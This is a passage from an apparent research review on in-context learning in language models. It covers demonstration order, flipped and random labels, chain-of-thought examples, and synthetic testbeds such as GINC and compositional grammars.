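Qin and colleagues also excluded the demonstrations from their comparison of templates. They asked whether adding examples makes a model less sensitive to formatting changes, but not whether reordering the examples changes its answers.

### An order effect that survives tuning

Ok and Lee (2026) studied a different kind of order in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, placing a reading passage either before or after the question and answer options. They tested 21 transformers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four reading-comprehension datasets. Accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last.

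Instruction tuning left this gap almost unchanged on average. Across nine pairs of models, the gap averaged 14.7 points in the base versions and 14.1 in the tuned ones, though it narrowed from 16.7 to 12.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B and widened from 16.1 to 18.6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Showing the models five demonstrations in the unfavorable order raised accuracy by only about 3 points.

Ok and Lee trace the gap to causal attention, the rule that each token can draw only on earlier tokens. If the options come before the passage, the model processes them without having seen it and can't revise its internal states for them afterwards. Two interventions support this explanation. When the passage came first, blocking the options from drawing on it lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points in prompts that had put the options first.

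The results for other architectures are more mixed. Flan-T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to every other, had a gap of only 2.3 points. BERT and similar models had almost no gap, but they scored no better than guessing, so this is weak evidence. FalconMamba-7B, a state-space model that also reads from left to right, had a gap of 18.5 points. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a commercial model from Google, had a gap of 11.8 points, which shrank to 2.0 when it was prompted to reason step by step.

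None of this directly measures sensitivity to the order of demonstrations, but it does show how architecture can produce an order effect. Any testbed that uses a causal transformer has the same restriction, whatever its training data. If that restriction makes its answers depend on order, the match with few-shot prompting is not evidence that its artificial corpus resembles text. Recency bias is more informative because it specifies which positions should have more influence, although architecture could contribute to that too.

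### When worked examples stop helping

The usefulness of demonstrations may be changing. In mathematics, few-shot prompts often include chain-of-thought demonstrations, which show the reasoning before the answer. These demonstrations once got models to reason step by step, but many newer models do so without them.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Mathstral-7B had special training in mathematical reasoning, while the other two are general instruction-tuned models. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last two columns give the best result with 1 to 16 randomly chosen examples, taken either from the dataset or from the model's own correct solutions.

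| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Dataset examples | Model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Dataset examples lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost 10 points compared with giving it the problem alone. They hurt Qwen much less. Pushkin and colleagues write that Qwen scored at most 83.4% with dataset examples, but their results include a score of 87.6%, only a point below its score without examples. Llama gained 13 points from dataset examples, though asking it to think step by step helped slightly more.

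Pushkin and colleagues argue that human-written examples distract a model by making it adapt to an unfamiliar style. Using the models' own solutions as examples removed most or all of the loss, which fits this explanation. The scoring method can also produce part of the apparent effect. With one dataset example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a rule searched for the answer after a fixed marker, and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked it to state the final number.

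Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that a scoring problem favored demonstrations. Common evaluation software took the last number in an output as the answer and missed answers that models had put in a box, as the prompt requested. Demonstrations appeared to help because they led models to write answers in a form the software could read. With the scoring corrected, recent models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B usually did about as well or better without demonstrations on both GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems. Older models such as Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B still improved with demonstrations, as did the small Llama-3.2-1B.

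Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models example solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to produce long chains of reasoning, and by the larger Qwen2.5-Max. These examples generally worked better than standard ones but rarely beat a prompt with no examples. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually did little harm, and they conclude that the models tend to ignore the examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because examples lowered Mathstral's score by 10 points, which they couldn't have done if the model had ignored them.

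Both studies tested only mathematics, and neither compared tuned models with their base versions. DeepSeek-R1 supplied demonstrations but was not tested, so the results do not show how models like it respond to worked examples.

Still, they make "accuracy rises with demonstrations" a poor general target. Under the Bayesian average, a model that can already identify and solve the task from the question gains little from more evidence about which task it is. With unrelated labels, however, even a very capable model needs the demonstrations, because nothing in a review reveals whether "foo" stands for favorable. Researchers should compare in-context learning curves on tasks with such labels, or at least report accuracy without demonstrations alongside the curve. Declines caused by adding too many demonstrations are a separate problem.

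### How stable each signature is

The table combines these results with those of the preceding sections.

| Signature | Across families and sizes | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels lower confidence more than accuracy | Direction fairly stable, size of the loss varies widely | Labels mattered even less in MetaICL; little evidence on instruction tuning |
| Following flipped labels | Varies with size, family and number of demonstrations | Weaker in Flan-PaLM and Llama-3.1-8B, partly restored by symbol tuning; text-davinci-002 still followed flips |
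| Learning unrelated labels | Usually better in larger models | Better in Flan-PaLM, better still after symbol tuning |
| Sensitivity to demonstration order | Widespread, but much smaller in recent tests than in GPT-3 | Few direct comparisons of base and tuned versions |
| Majority-label, recency and common-token bias | Best documented in GPT-3; strong single-label effects in six newer small models | Few direct comparisons |
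| Sensitivity to formatting | Widespread, with no steady decline in accuracy spread as size grows | Internal sensitivity falls; large accuracy spreads remain in some tuned models |
| Gain from worked math examples | Common in older or weaker models, small or negative in several newer ones | No comparison of base and tuned versions |

### Choosing a reference model

Whether a testbed passes can depend on which model is used as the reference. If a testbed's models learn to follow flipped labels after 32 demonstrations, they match the base PaLM model that followed flips best, but not Flan-PaLM. If Flan-PaLM were the reference, a testbed whose models never learned the flip could pass.

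Researchers should therefore use base models as the reference for a testbed trained only on next-token prediction. Both have the same kind of training, so a difference between them is more likely to reflect the data, size or architecture. The match is imperfect because developers now sometimes include labeled or instruction-like data in pretraining, as MiniCPM's developers did. Base models with documented training data are therefore better references than those whose data are secret.

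An instruction-tuned model is a fair reference if the testbed also has a second stage of training. The experimenter could train a model on an artificial corpus, then fine-tune one copy on tasks with familiar labels and explicit task descriptions, and another on tasks with arbitrary labels. If the PaLM results carry over, the first copy will learn unrelated labels faster but resist flipped ones, and the second will resist flipped labels less. This would test whether the testbed responds to training as real models do, a match that is harder to produce by adjusting a single number.

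Comparisons should also state which generation of models the reference behavior comes from. A testbed tuned to reproduce GPT-3's large order effects, for example, might describe GPT-3 well and later models badly. Testing it against base models from several generations would show which of its matches depend on the model chosen.

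## What have language-like synthetic corpora been shown to reproduce?

Xie and colleagues built GINC to go with their Bayesian account of in-context learning and compared the models they trained on it with GPT-3, which is also a base model.

### How GINC generates its text

A hidden Markov model moves through a series of hidden states, each of which determines a visible token. The probability of each new state depends only on the current one. In GINC, a state has two parts, an entity and a property. If the tokens were English words, the entity might be Einstein, the property his nationality and the token "German". A table of 10 entities by 10 properties lists the token for each combination. One property always produces the delimiter, a backslash. The other entries are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50, 100 or 150 tokens.

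A document comes about as follows:

1. Choose one of five concepts, all equally likely. A concept is a set of probabilities for which property follows which.
2. Choose a starting entity and property, almost uniformly.
3. Output the token for that combination.
4. Choose the next property according to the concept, and keep the same entity with a probability of at least 0.9.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the document has 10,240 tokens.

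The training corpus has 1,000 such documents, or about 10 million tokens. All five concepts share a token table and the rules for changing entities, so they differ only in how properties follow one another. A model predicts a document better if it infers the document's concept.

To make a prompt, the experimenters choose a concept and a starting property. For each demonstration, they pick a random entity and generate 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens. The last token is the label and the others are the input. A prompt has 0 to 64 demonstrations, separated by delimiters, followed by a query without its last token. The right answer is the most probable next token under the prompt's concept, so a perfect predictor that knew the concept would score 100%.

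### Evidence against unnatural joins

In a GINC prompt, the unnatural transitions are jumps back to the starting property after each delimiter, usually with a different entity. These jumps can be misleading, because a wrong concept may make them look less improbable than the right one does. The theorem mentioned in the first section requires each demonstration to provide enough evidence to outweigh them. Xie and colleagues call this condition distinguishability:

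$$\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}}+\epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the concept behind the prompt, $\theta$ is any other concept, and $\ell$ is the number of tokens in a demonstration. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}_j$ measures how strongly token $j$ favors $\theta^*$ over $\theta$ on average, in natural log units. The terms on the right limit how misleading the start of a demonstration and the delimiter can be. If the condition holds for every other concept, the prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of demonstrations grows.

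Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token provides 0.5 units of evidence and the two error terms add up to 2. Three-token demonstrations provide 1.5 units, which is less than the error. Five-token demonstrations provide 2.5, which exceeds the error by 0.5, so the odds of the wrong concept eventually shrink by a factor of at least $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, with each demonstration. Because input tokens also count as evidence, longer inputs can help even without extra labels.

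The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it may be too strict for much of GINC. The term $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ is the logarithm of $1/c$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that a document starts in any given state. With 100 states, $c$ is at most 0.01, so $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ is at least 4.6. Three-token demonstrations would therefore need more than 1.5 units of evidence per token, even without the delimiter term. Xie and colleagues also concede that the way they start each demonstration may violate one of the theorem's assumptions. When concepts are too similar to meet the condition, a second theorem shows that the error still shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\ell$.

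In the experiments, accuracy rose with both the number and length of demonstrations. Xie and colleagues then tested the effect of length on GPT-3 using LAMBADA, a passage-completion task. GPT-3 scored 69.8% with five demonstrations of 200 to 300 characters and 70.7% with five of 500 to 600 characters, even though the test passages were short. Repeating the short demonstrations to match the total length of the long ones gave 69.6%, while using ten different short ones gave 71.4%. The differences are in the predicted direction but small, and the demonstrations came from pools of only 47 examples. Still, the experiment is valuable because it tested a prediction of the testbed's theory on a real model.

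### Accuracy by model size

Xie and colleagues trained transformers of three sizes and an LSTM. The table gives accuracy with 64 demonstrations of ten tokens each, averaged over five training runs, with 95% intervals. Validation loss measures error in predicting the next token in new documents, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Vocabulary 50 | Vocabulary 100 | Vocabulary 150 | Validation loss, vocabulary 50 |
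|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29M | 60.2 ± 5.7 | 67.4 ± 4.7 | 92.8 ± 1.9 | 1.50 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85M | 81.2 ± 7.1 | 84.6 ± 3.0 | 98.4 ± 0.4 | 1.33 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115M | 84.7 ± 3.4 | 88.7 ± 1.6 | 98.1 ± 0.5 | 1.33 |
| LSTM | 28M | 95.8 ± 1.1 | 95.8 ± 1.5 | 99.2 ± 1.1 | 1.35 |

The larger transformers did better than the 4-layer one, which matches what Brown and colleagues found for GPT-3. Most of this gain could come from better next-token prediction, since the 4-layer model had a clearly higher loss. Xie and colleagues emphasize the comparison between the 12-layer and 16-layer models. At a vocabulary size of 50, the two had equal losses, but accuracy rose from 81.2% with 12 layers to 84.7% with 16. They suggest that size may improve in-context learning beyond its effect on pretraining loss.

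The evidence for an effect of model size is thin. At vocabulary 50, the interval for the 16-layer model lies within the interval for the 12-layer model, and at vocabulary 150 the two models were practically tied. The 16-layer model also had a different learning-rate schedule, so size was not the only difference.

The LSTM had the fewest parameters and the highest accuracy at every vocabulary size, even though its loss was slightly higher than that of the two larger transformers. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may suit this data because, like hidden Markov models, they carry a state forward from token to token. GINC may help explain which data lead to in-context learning, but since a network without attention can do very well on it, it gives no reason to think that the transformer architecture is essential.

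Accuracy in GINC also rose with vocabulary size, although more tokens mean more possible wrong answers. With 50 tokens for 90 cells of the table, each token appears in nearly two cells on average, so a model often can't identify the current entity and property. With 150 tokens there is less ambiguity. Some of the errors are therefore failures to identify the current state rather than the task.

### Order effects and the cost of the first demonstrations

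Xie and colleagues tested the effect of demonstration order using the design that Zhao and colleagues had used on GPT-3. They took ten sets of four demonstrations, all from a single concept, and tested each set in all 24 orders. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set.

This is more like the 39-point swing in GPT-3 than the smaller effects in newer models. If the differences are between the best and worst orders, the same rough conversion gives standard deviations of about 2.5 to 10 points, compared with 1.2 to 3.6 in the earlier table of results from Li and colleagues.

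The test used only the 4-layer transformer at vocabulary 50, the least accurate model in the table. A more accurate model might have been less sensitive to order. Xie and colleagues showed that order matters in GINC, but they did not measure which positions had the most influence, so the result does not establish a recency bias. They also did not compare the spread with that of an ideal predictor, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from the data.

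The other parallel with GPT-3 is that demonstrations can lower accuracy. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 sometimes did better with no demonstrations than with one or a few, for example on LAMBADA. Xie and colleagues found the same in a modified version of GINC with 12 concepts, a vocabulary of 100 and far more predictable transitions between properties. Accuracy fell with the first few demonstrations and could recover as more were added.

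"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" suggests that accuracy drops at first because the unfamiliar structure of the prompt distracts the model. This is plausible for data as predictable as GINC. The query's own tokens probably reveal much about the concept, and a single unnatural jump is very improbable under a concept that allows few transitions. But Zhao and colleagues traced a similar drop in GPT-3 to majority-label bias. If that explanation also applied to GINC, the wrong answers should often be copies of the demonstration's label. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations, so the drops in GINC and GPT-3 may have different causes.

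### What the corpus needs to contain

The researchers removed parts of GINC's structure and retrained the 4-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 50. When all documents had the same concept, accuracy no longer rose with more demonstrations. When the transitions were random, in-context learning also failed, even though the corpus contained every possible pair of neighboring tokens. Xie and colleagues conclude that the mixture of concepts is crucial. When the entity could change more freely, in-context learning still worked, though less well at the smallest vocabulary.

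In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from pretraining. GINC's models thus recognize tasks but do not learn new ones. Real models are not so strictly limited, as Kossen and colleagues showed in their experiment with private messages.

This mismatch may come from the small number of concepts rather than the use of hidden Markov models. With only five concepts, a model can effectively reduce its training loss by memorizing each one. Training models on GINC with hundreds or thousands of concepts, then repeating the test on new concepts, would show whether they shift from memorizing to generalizing, as Wurgaft and colleagues' models did.

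### What the comparison with GPT-3 left out

Xie and colleagues did not replace the labels in their demonstrations with random, flipped or meaningless ones. GINC's prompts contain some labels that would count as wrong, because each demonstration's last token is drawn at random while the scored answer is always the most probable token. But Xie and colleagues did not vary how often this happened, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. Later work deliberately added noisy labels to GINC prompts.

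They did not measure majority-label, recency or common-token bias separately either.

Xie and colleagues also relied on resemblance when they compared GINC with GPT-3. They observed an effect in GINC and pointed to a similar one in GPT-3, but they did not compute the same score for both systems or set a threshold below which the match would fail. Almost any order effect, whether 5 points or 50, would therefore have counted as a match. The LSTM's lead and the failure on new concepts had no comparable influence on the verdict, because no one had specified in advance which results would count against the testbed.

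Other researchers have since adopted GINC. For example, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* to test a theory that in-context learning emerges when a model generalizes to new sequences and topics. This reuse makes GINC a common standard for testing theories, but does not by itself show that GINC behaves like real text.

### A corpus built by recombining operations

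A fixed list of concepts is a poor model of language because people constantly combine familiar operations in new ways. In *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, Hahn and Goyal (2023) therefore proposed the compositional attribute grammar, a generator that can express an unlimited number of tasks.

The grammar first produces a tree of operations and then turns the tree into text. Unlike in an ordinary phrase grammar, branches of the tree can share objects. One branch might name a country and another its capital, with both referring to France. The grammar can also repeat a branch for different objects, which yields a list of countries with their capitals. Few-shot prompts have the same form, with one operation applied to each object in turn.

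Hahn and Goyal proved that an ideal next-token predictor for such text makes a limited number of errors on a new task:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{n} e_m \;\le\; C\,(R_n + D)$$

Here $e_m$ is the average error when the prompt has $m-1$ demonstrations. $D$ is the task's description length, the number of nodes in the tree that expresses the task. $R_n$, the iteration complexity, measures how much more complicated it is to repeat an operation on $n$ objects than to perform it once. $C$ depends on the grammar but not on the task or on $n$. If the right-hand side were 6, for example, the average error over prompts with up to 59 demonstrations would be at most 10%.

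The proof relies on a preference for simple explanations. For a predictor trained on compositional text, a repeated operation is a far more probable cause of the pattern in a prompt than coincidence. Tasks with longer descriptions start out less probable, so the model needs more demonstrations to find them. The theorem does not specify the value of $C$, so it predicts which tasks will be harder but not how accurate a model will be.

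To test the theory, Hahn and Goyal created a small world of 30 objects and 10 functions, each of which maps every object to an object. They generated documents with random scripts, which could loop over ten randomly chosen objects, find an object related to another by a function, output an object, or choose between two actions. They trained transformers with 14 to 85 million parameters on 500 million tokens of this text. They also trained models on three simpler corpora from the same world: ready-made prompts for single functions, text from five hidden Markov models in the style of GINC, and text from a different hidden Markov model for every document.

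The test prompts had 2 to 14 demonstrations. Some asked for the value of a function, and others involved logically combining several functions, sorting pairs of objects into two classes, or applying one function to the result of another.

Only the compositional corpus led to above-chance accuracy on every group of tasks, and even then accuracy on the two-class tasks was well short of perfect. Models trained on the ready-made prompts learned only to evaluate single functions. The corpus with five hidden Markov models did not lead to in-context learning on any of these tasks. This is compatible with the GINC results, because Xie and colleagues used prompts that closely followed their own training data, but it suggests that GINC's success depends on that similarity. When each document had a new hidden Markov model, the trained models did better than chance on the logical combinations, which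 fits the idea that five concepts are too few.

Loops produce text very much like a prompt, so training may have included the test tasks. To check this, Hahn and Goyal removed every document that contained a valid prompt for any of the tasks with at least four demonstrations, fewer than 0.02% of the documents, and retrained the models. Accuracy after retraining was highly correlated with accuracy before. In-context learning disappeared without loops or without the ability to introduce related objects, but removing the choice between two actions did no visible harm.

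### Sudden gains and intermediate steps

Hahn and Goyal compare two results with the behavior of large language models. The first is that abilities appeared suddenly during training. Accuracy on many tasks stayed at chance for a while and then rose quickly, even though the pretraining loss fell smoothly. Larger models gained most on the complicated tasks.

The sudden rise happened during training, whereas Wei and colleagues described abilities that appear as models grow, so the resemblance is looser than it seems. Hahn and Goyal tested only four model sizes, too few to show whether accuracy jumps at some size or climbs gradually. They also measured accuracy, which can hide gradual changes in probability.

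Hahn and Goyal tested the effect of showing intermediate steps on a task where the model had to apply two functions in a row. The demonstrations gave either the final answer alone or the answer with the intermediate result before or after it. Giving the intermediate result first helped most and allowed even the smallest model to solve the task. Giving it afterwards helped only large models, and helped them less.

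When a task chained two functions that had never occurred in the same training script, even the largest model failed to answer directly. It succeeded when it also produced the intermediate result, and the smallest model succeeded when that result came before the answer. A second theorem accounts for why putting the intermediate result first helps. Each step then requires identifying only one function, so the error depends on that function's description length rather than the whole chain's.

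Hahn and Goyal then gave similar tasks to a real model, text-davinci-003 from the InstructGPT family. The objects were random ten-letter strings, and the functions were operations such as reversing a string or swapping its first and last letters. Accuracy rose with more demonstrations, and rose earlier on simpler tasks. The model had difficulty combining operations, and intermediate results helped more when they came before the answer than after it. On the two-class tasks, the real model did better than the testbed's models.

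This comparison is stronger than the one between GINC and GPT-3 because both systems were tested on tasks with the same logical structure. But it covers only one real model, which had further training after pretraining. The tuning data may have contained worked solutions, so the benefit of giving steps first might not come from the compositional structure of the pretraining text.

Hahn and Goyal also published a scorecard, restated here.

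| Property | Compositional testbed | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises with more demonstrations | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks with longer descriptions are harder | Yes | Yes, in text-davinci-003 |
| Giving intermediate steps first beats answering directly | Yes | Yes |
| Giving steps before the answer beats giving them after | Yes | Yes |
| More functions in the world make tasks harder | Yes | Unknown |
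| More objects in the world do not make tasks harder | Yes | Unknown |
| Models combine functions that never occurred together | Yes | Unknown |
| Both natural and unnatural prompts work | Not applicable | Yes |

The last row is the most relevant to flipped labels. Hahn and Goyal argue from their theory that natural prompts should need fewer demonstrations, and that a sufficiently strong predictor should eventually follow even permuted labels, such as "animal" for volleyball. They could not test this in their corpus because no input-label pairing there is more natural than another. The theorem also describes an ideal predictor and has no term for model size, so it does not by itself explain why larger PaLM models followed flipped labels more readily than smaller ones.

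### Recalling facts from a new kind of prompt

Many few-shot prompts require the model to recall facts it learned in training. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora et al., 2026) introduces a testbed for this case. A prompt might list Niagara Falls with Canada and the Colosseum with Italy, then end with the Parthenon. To answer "Greece", the model has to infer that the prompt is about countries rather than, say, construction dates, and then recall the right country from its weights.

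The artificial corpus has 256 subjects, each with eight types of attribute. Each pretraining sequence gives several attributes of a single subject. Eighty filler tokens, which the experimenters call grammar, precede each attribute. A separate Markov chain generates the filler for each attribute type, so the filler's statistics indicate whether a country or a date is coming, much as the words "is located in" would. Each test prompt pairs subjects with attributes of one type and contains no filler.

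After pretraining, a two-layer transformer could recall the facts when the filler was present, but its accuracy on the test prompts was close to zero. Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps, a tenth of the pretraining, on prompts about half of the subjects. After that, it answered correctly even about the other half, for which fine-tuning had supplied no facts. Fine-tuning on sequences with one to five filler tokens before each attribute also worked, although the test prompts had none. The model had apparently learned a new way to use facts from pretraining.

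The failure after pretraining does not match how real base models behave. GPT-3 had no such second stage, yet it completed most facts correctly in the four-shot tests by Zhao and colleagues. The synthetic model probably fails because each pretraining sequence is about one subject, so it never sees the same type of fact listed for several subjects. Web text contains many such lists. GINC's documents also move between entities, up to about a thousand times each, and Hahn and Goyal's loops apply the same operation to ten objects. In their view, GINC depends on a hidden assumption that similar text about different entities tends to appear together.

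An experiment could check this explanation by adding a small share of sequences about several subjects to the pretraining corpus and measuring how many it takes for recall to work without fine-tuning. Vasudeva and colleagues mention mixing pretraining and fine-tuning data as a question for future work.

Of the signatures listed earlier, the researchers measured only the in-context learning curve. The fine-tuned model's accuracy rose over the first demonstrations and then leveled off. This pattern is a weak criterion, and they did not compare the curve with one from a real language model. They report no tests with wrong labels, reordered demonstrations or unbalanced answers.

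The testbed would suit a flipped-label test because, unlike a regression testbed, it stores facts that a prompt can contradict. Experimenters could write demonstrations that place every Greek landmark in Italy and every Italian one in Greece, then count how many the model needs to see before it answers "Italy" for the Parthenon.

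## Which testbeds reproduce the effects of wrong and flipped labels?

The best possible predictor for a corpus resists wrong labels only if the corpus favors some ways of labeling over others. A general version of the two-task example from the first section makes this precise. It is only an illustration. The usual mapping from inputs to labels competes with its inverse, which has prior probability $p$. Under either mapping, a label is wrong with probability $e$. A prompt has $n$ demonstrations, and a share $q$ of them have flipped labels. The log odds in favor of the usual mapping are then

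$$\ln\frac{1-p}{p}+n(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The first term is the semantic prior and the second is the evidence from the prompt. With $p=0.001$ and $e=0.1$, the prior contributes 6.9 and each flipped label subtracts 2.2. After three flipped labels the total is 0.3, which still slightly favors the usual mapping. A fourth brings the total to −1.9 and reverses the answer.

Random labels correspond to $q=0.5$, where the second term is zero on average and the prior stays in place. But individual prompts vary. With 16 random labels, 23% of prompts contain at least ten flipped ones, which is enough to reverse the answer. With 64 random labels, enough are flipped to reverse the answer in 35% of prompts. Accuracy therefore drifts toward 50% as prompts get longer.

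The formula also implies that the training data must include both the inverse mapping and some wrong labels. If the inverse mapping never occurs, $p$ is zero and no number of flipped labels can reverse the answer. If training labels are never wrong, $e$ is zero and a single flipped label rules out the usual mapping.

### Why plain regression cannot show the effect

Many regression testbeds have no preferred task. Take one input dimension, with labels $y=wx$ plus noise and a slope $w$ drawn from a normal distribution around zero. A slope and its opposite are equally likely, so $p$ is in effect one half. After $k$ demonstrations, the best estimate of the slope is

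$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\lambda+\sum_i x_i^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the label noise divided by the variance of the slopes. If the labels are random and unrelated to the inputs, this estimate is zero on average, and any deviation from zero is fitted noise. The model would do better with no demonstrations at all. If every label is flipped, the estimate changes sign exactly, so the model follows flipped labels as quickly as correct ones. Such a testbed cannot show insensitivity to labels because the model has no stored answer to fall back on.

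A single preferred slope $m$ is enough to change this. The estimate becomes

$$\hat w=\frac{\lambda m+\sum_i x_iy_i}{\lambda+\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Suppose that $m$ is also the right slope and that every input is 1 or −1. With random labels, the average estimate is $\lambda m/(\lambda+k)$, which has the right sign but shrinks as demonstrations are added. With flipped labels, it is $(\lambda-k)m/(\lambda+k)$, which changes sign only once $k$ exceeds $\lambda$. Real models behave roughly this way.

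### Choosing a group of tasks, then adjusting it

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, built a regression testbed with several groups of tasks. Each task consists of a weight vector $w$, which turns inputs into labels, and a mean $\mu$, around which the inputs lie. The tasks in each group are scattered around a preferred task $(\mu_m,w_m)$. For example, one group might have positive slopes and inputs near +1, and another negative slopes and inputs near −1.

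The ideal prediction for a query $x$ is

$$\hat y=x^\top\sum_m \tilde\pi_m\,\tilde w_m$$

Here $\tilde\pi_m$ is the probability of group $m$ given the prompt, and $\tilde w_m$ is the group's center after an update. Demonstrations therefore change the groups' probabilities and shift each group's center toward the function that fits the prompt. In one dimension, the shift follows the formula above, with the group's center as the preferred slope.

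Re-weighting is fast because evidence multiplies from one demonstration to the next. Shifting is slow when the tasks within a group are very similar, because $\lambda$ is then large. The predictor mainly selects a known group when it has few demonstrations, which corresponds to task recognition, and moves the centers to the demonstrated function when it has many, which corresponds to task learning. The ten-layer transformers that Lin and Lee trained on this data came close to the ideal predictor, though less so as the number of dimensions or groups grew.

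A model can select the wrong group. Lin and Lee constructed prompts whose inputs resemble one group's while the labels follow another group's rule. In the one-dimensional version, the inputs lie around +1, like those of the group with slope −1, but the labels follow a slope of +1. Ignoring the small variation within groups, each demonstration's input favors the wrong group by 2 log units on average, while its label favors the right group by only 1. The odds of the wrong group therefore grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each demonstration. In calculations for one, two, three and more dimensions, the error rises at first and falls only after about 32 demonstrations, once the shift becomes the larger effect.

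Lin and Lee call this early ascent and offer it as an explanation for the drops in GPT-3's accuracy with few demonstrations. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with more. In their example of a wrongly selected skill, the prompt gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by an English question about the color of a banana. The model answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it.

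One prompt is weak support for an explanation of the LAMBADA result. Examining GPT-3's wrong answers on LAMBADA would be a better test. If the model selected the wrong skill, those answers should be correct for some other task, rather than the copied labels that majority-label bias would produce.

### Wrong labels help only up to a point

The same analysis predicts that a few demonstrations with wrong labels can help, but more can hurt. Suppose the demonstrations follow a rule close but not identical to a familiar task, and the experimenter scores answers by the familiar task. The first few demonstrations identify the right group, but with more of them the predictor starts to learn the wrong rule. Lin and Lee call this bounded efficacy. Their bound on the error has one part that shrinks exponentially as the group becomes clear and another that grows with the square of $k$ before leveling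 off.

The test of the prediction on GPT-4 used addition problems with a question mark in place of the plus sign and answers that were all one too large, as in 59 (?) 22 = 82. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each rule, calculated from the reported error rates.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary sum | Sum plus one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| 1 | 63.8 | 1.7 | 34.5 |
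| 2 | 66.1 | 4.1 | 29.8 |
| 4 | 50.7 | 39.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 75.6 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 14.9 | 83.2 | 1.9 |

As predicted, wrong answers in the prompt first made ordinary addition more likely, then replaced it. Without demonstrations, GPT-4 often replied that it could not tell which operation the question mark stood for. Even one wrong example gave it a strong hint, which probably explains much of the initial gain.

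"Sum plus one" is a consistent rule, so this test provides little evidence about random labels. To study those, Lin and Lee extended the classification experiment by Min and colleagues, whose longest prompts had 32 demonstrations. They used five of the original datasets and tested Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, two sizes of Llama 2, and GPT-4, which accept longer prompts. Error rates started to rise at far fewer demonstrations with random labels than with correct ones. This comparison rules out the possibility that the models simply did badly on long prompts.

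This is one of the better matches between a testbed and real models, since the theory predicted a rise that the shorter experiments had missed, although Kossen and colleagues had already seen some models lose accuracy with random labels in long prompts. Other theories also predict the rise. The two-task formula does so without groups or shifting, because random labels sometimes contain a run of flipped ones. Distinguishing the two explanations would require looking at individual prompts. If most of a prompt's labels happened to be flipped, the two-task model would give confident wrong answers, whereas slow shifting would mostly lower the model's confidence.

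The theorem on wrong labels does not cover fully flipped labels, because it assumes that the rule in the prompt is closer to the target group than to any other. Flipping the labels turns $w$ into $-w$. Since all the group centers have length one, $-w$ is the point farthest from the target, and any group with a different weight vector is closer to it. The testbed could still produce flipping, either by shifting the target group's center or by selecting a group near $-w$, but someone would have to measure how many demonstrations each method takes. Lin and Lee's ideal predictor, like Hahn and Goyal's theorem, has no term for model size, so it does not explain the PaLM results.

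### Why noise might affect larger models more

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* gives a theoretical analysis of the best solution for two very simple kinds of network when the network is small or large.

The first is a single layer of linear attention trained on linear regression. It adds up the labels in the prompt, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query:

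$$\hat y=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i\;x_i^\top U x_q$$

$M$ is the number of demonstrations, $x_q$ is the query, and the matrix $U$ determines which inputs count as similar. The size of the network is the rank $r$ of $U$, the number of independent input directions the network can use. The best network of rank $r$ uses only the $r$ directions in which inputs vary most.

Suppose that the right labels depend only on those $r$ directions and that the prompt adds random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to them. If the prompts in training were long, the expected squared error is approximately

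$$\frac{(r+1)S+r\sigma^2}{M}$$

where $S$ is the variance of the labels without noise. A larger network that also uses irrelevant directions has the same formula with its own, higher rank. With invented values of $M=16$ and $S=1$, a network of rank 4 has an error of 0.31 without noise and 0.56 with $\sigma^2=1$. A network of rank 12 has errors of 0.81 and 1.56. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1, so noise makes the demonstrations useless to the large network while they still help the small one.

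In this example, the large network is also worse with correct labels, unlike large language models. In the theory, larger networks can do better when the labels depend on the additional directions, because they capture more of the signal. They also pick up more noise, so which size does better depends on the task.

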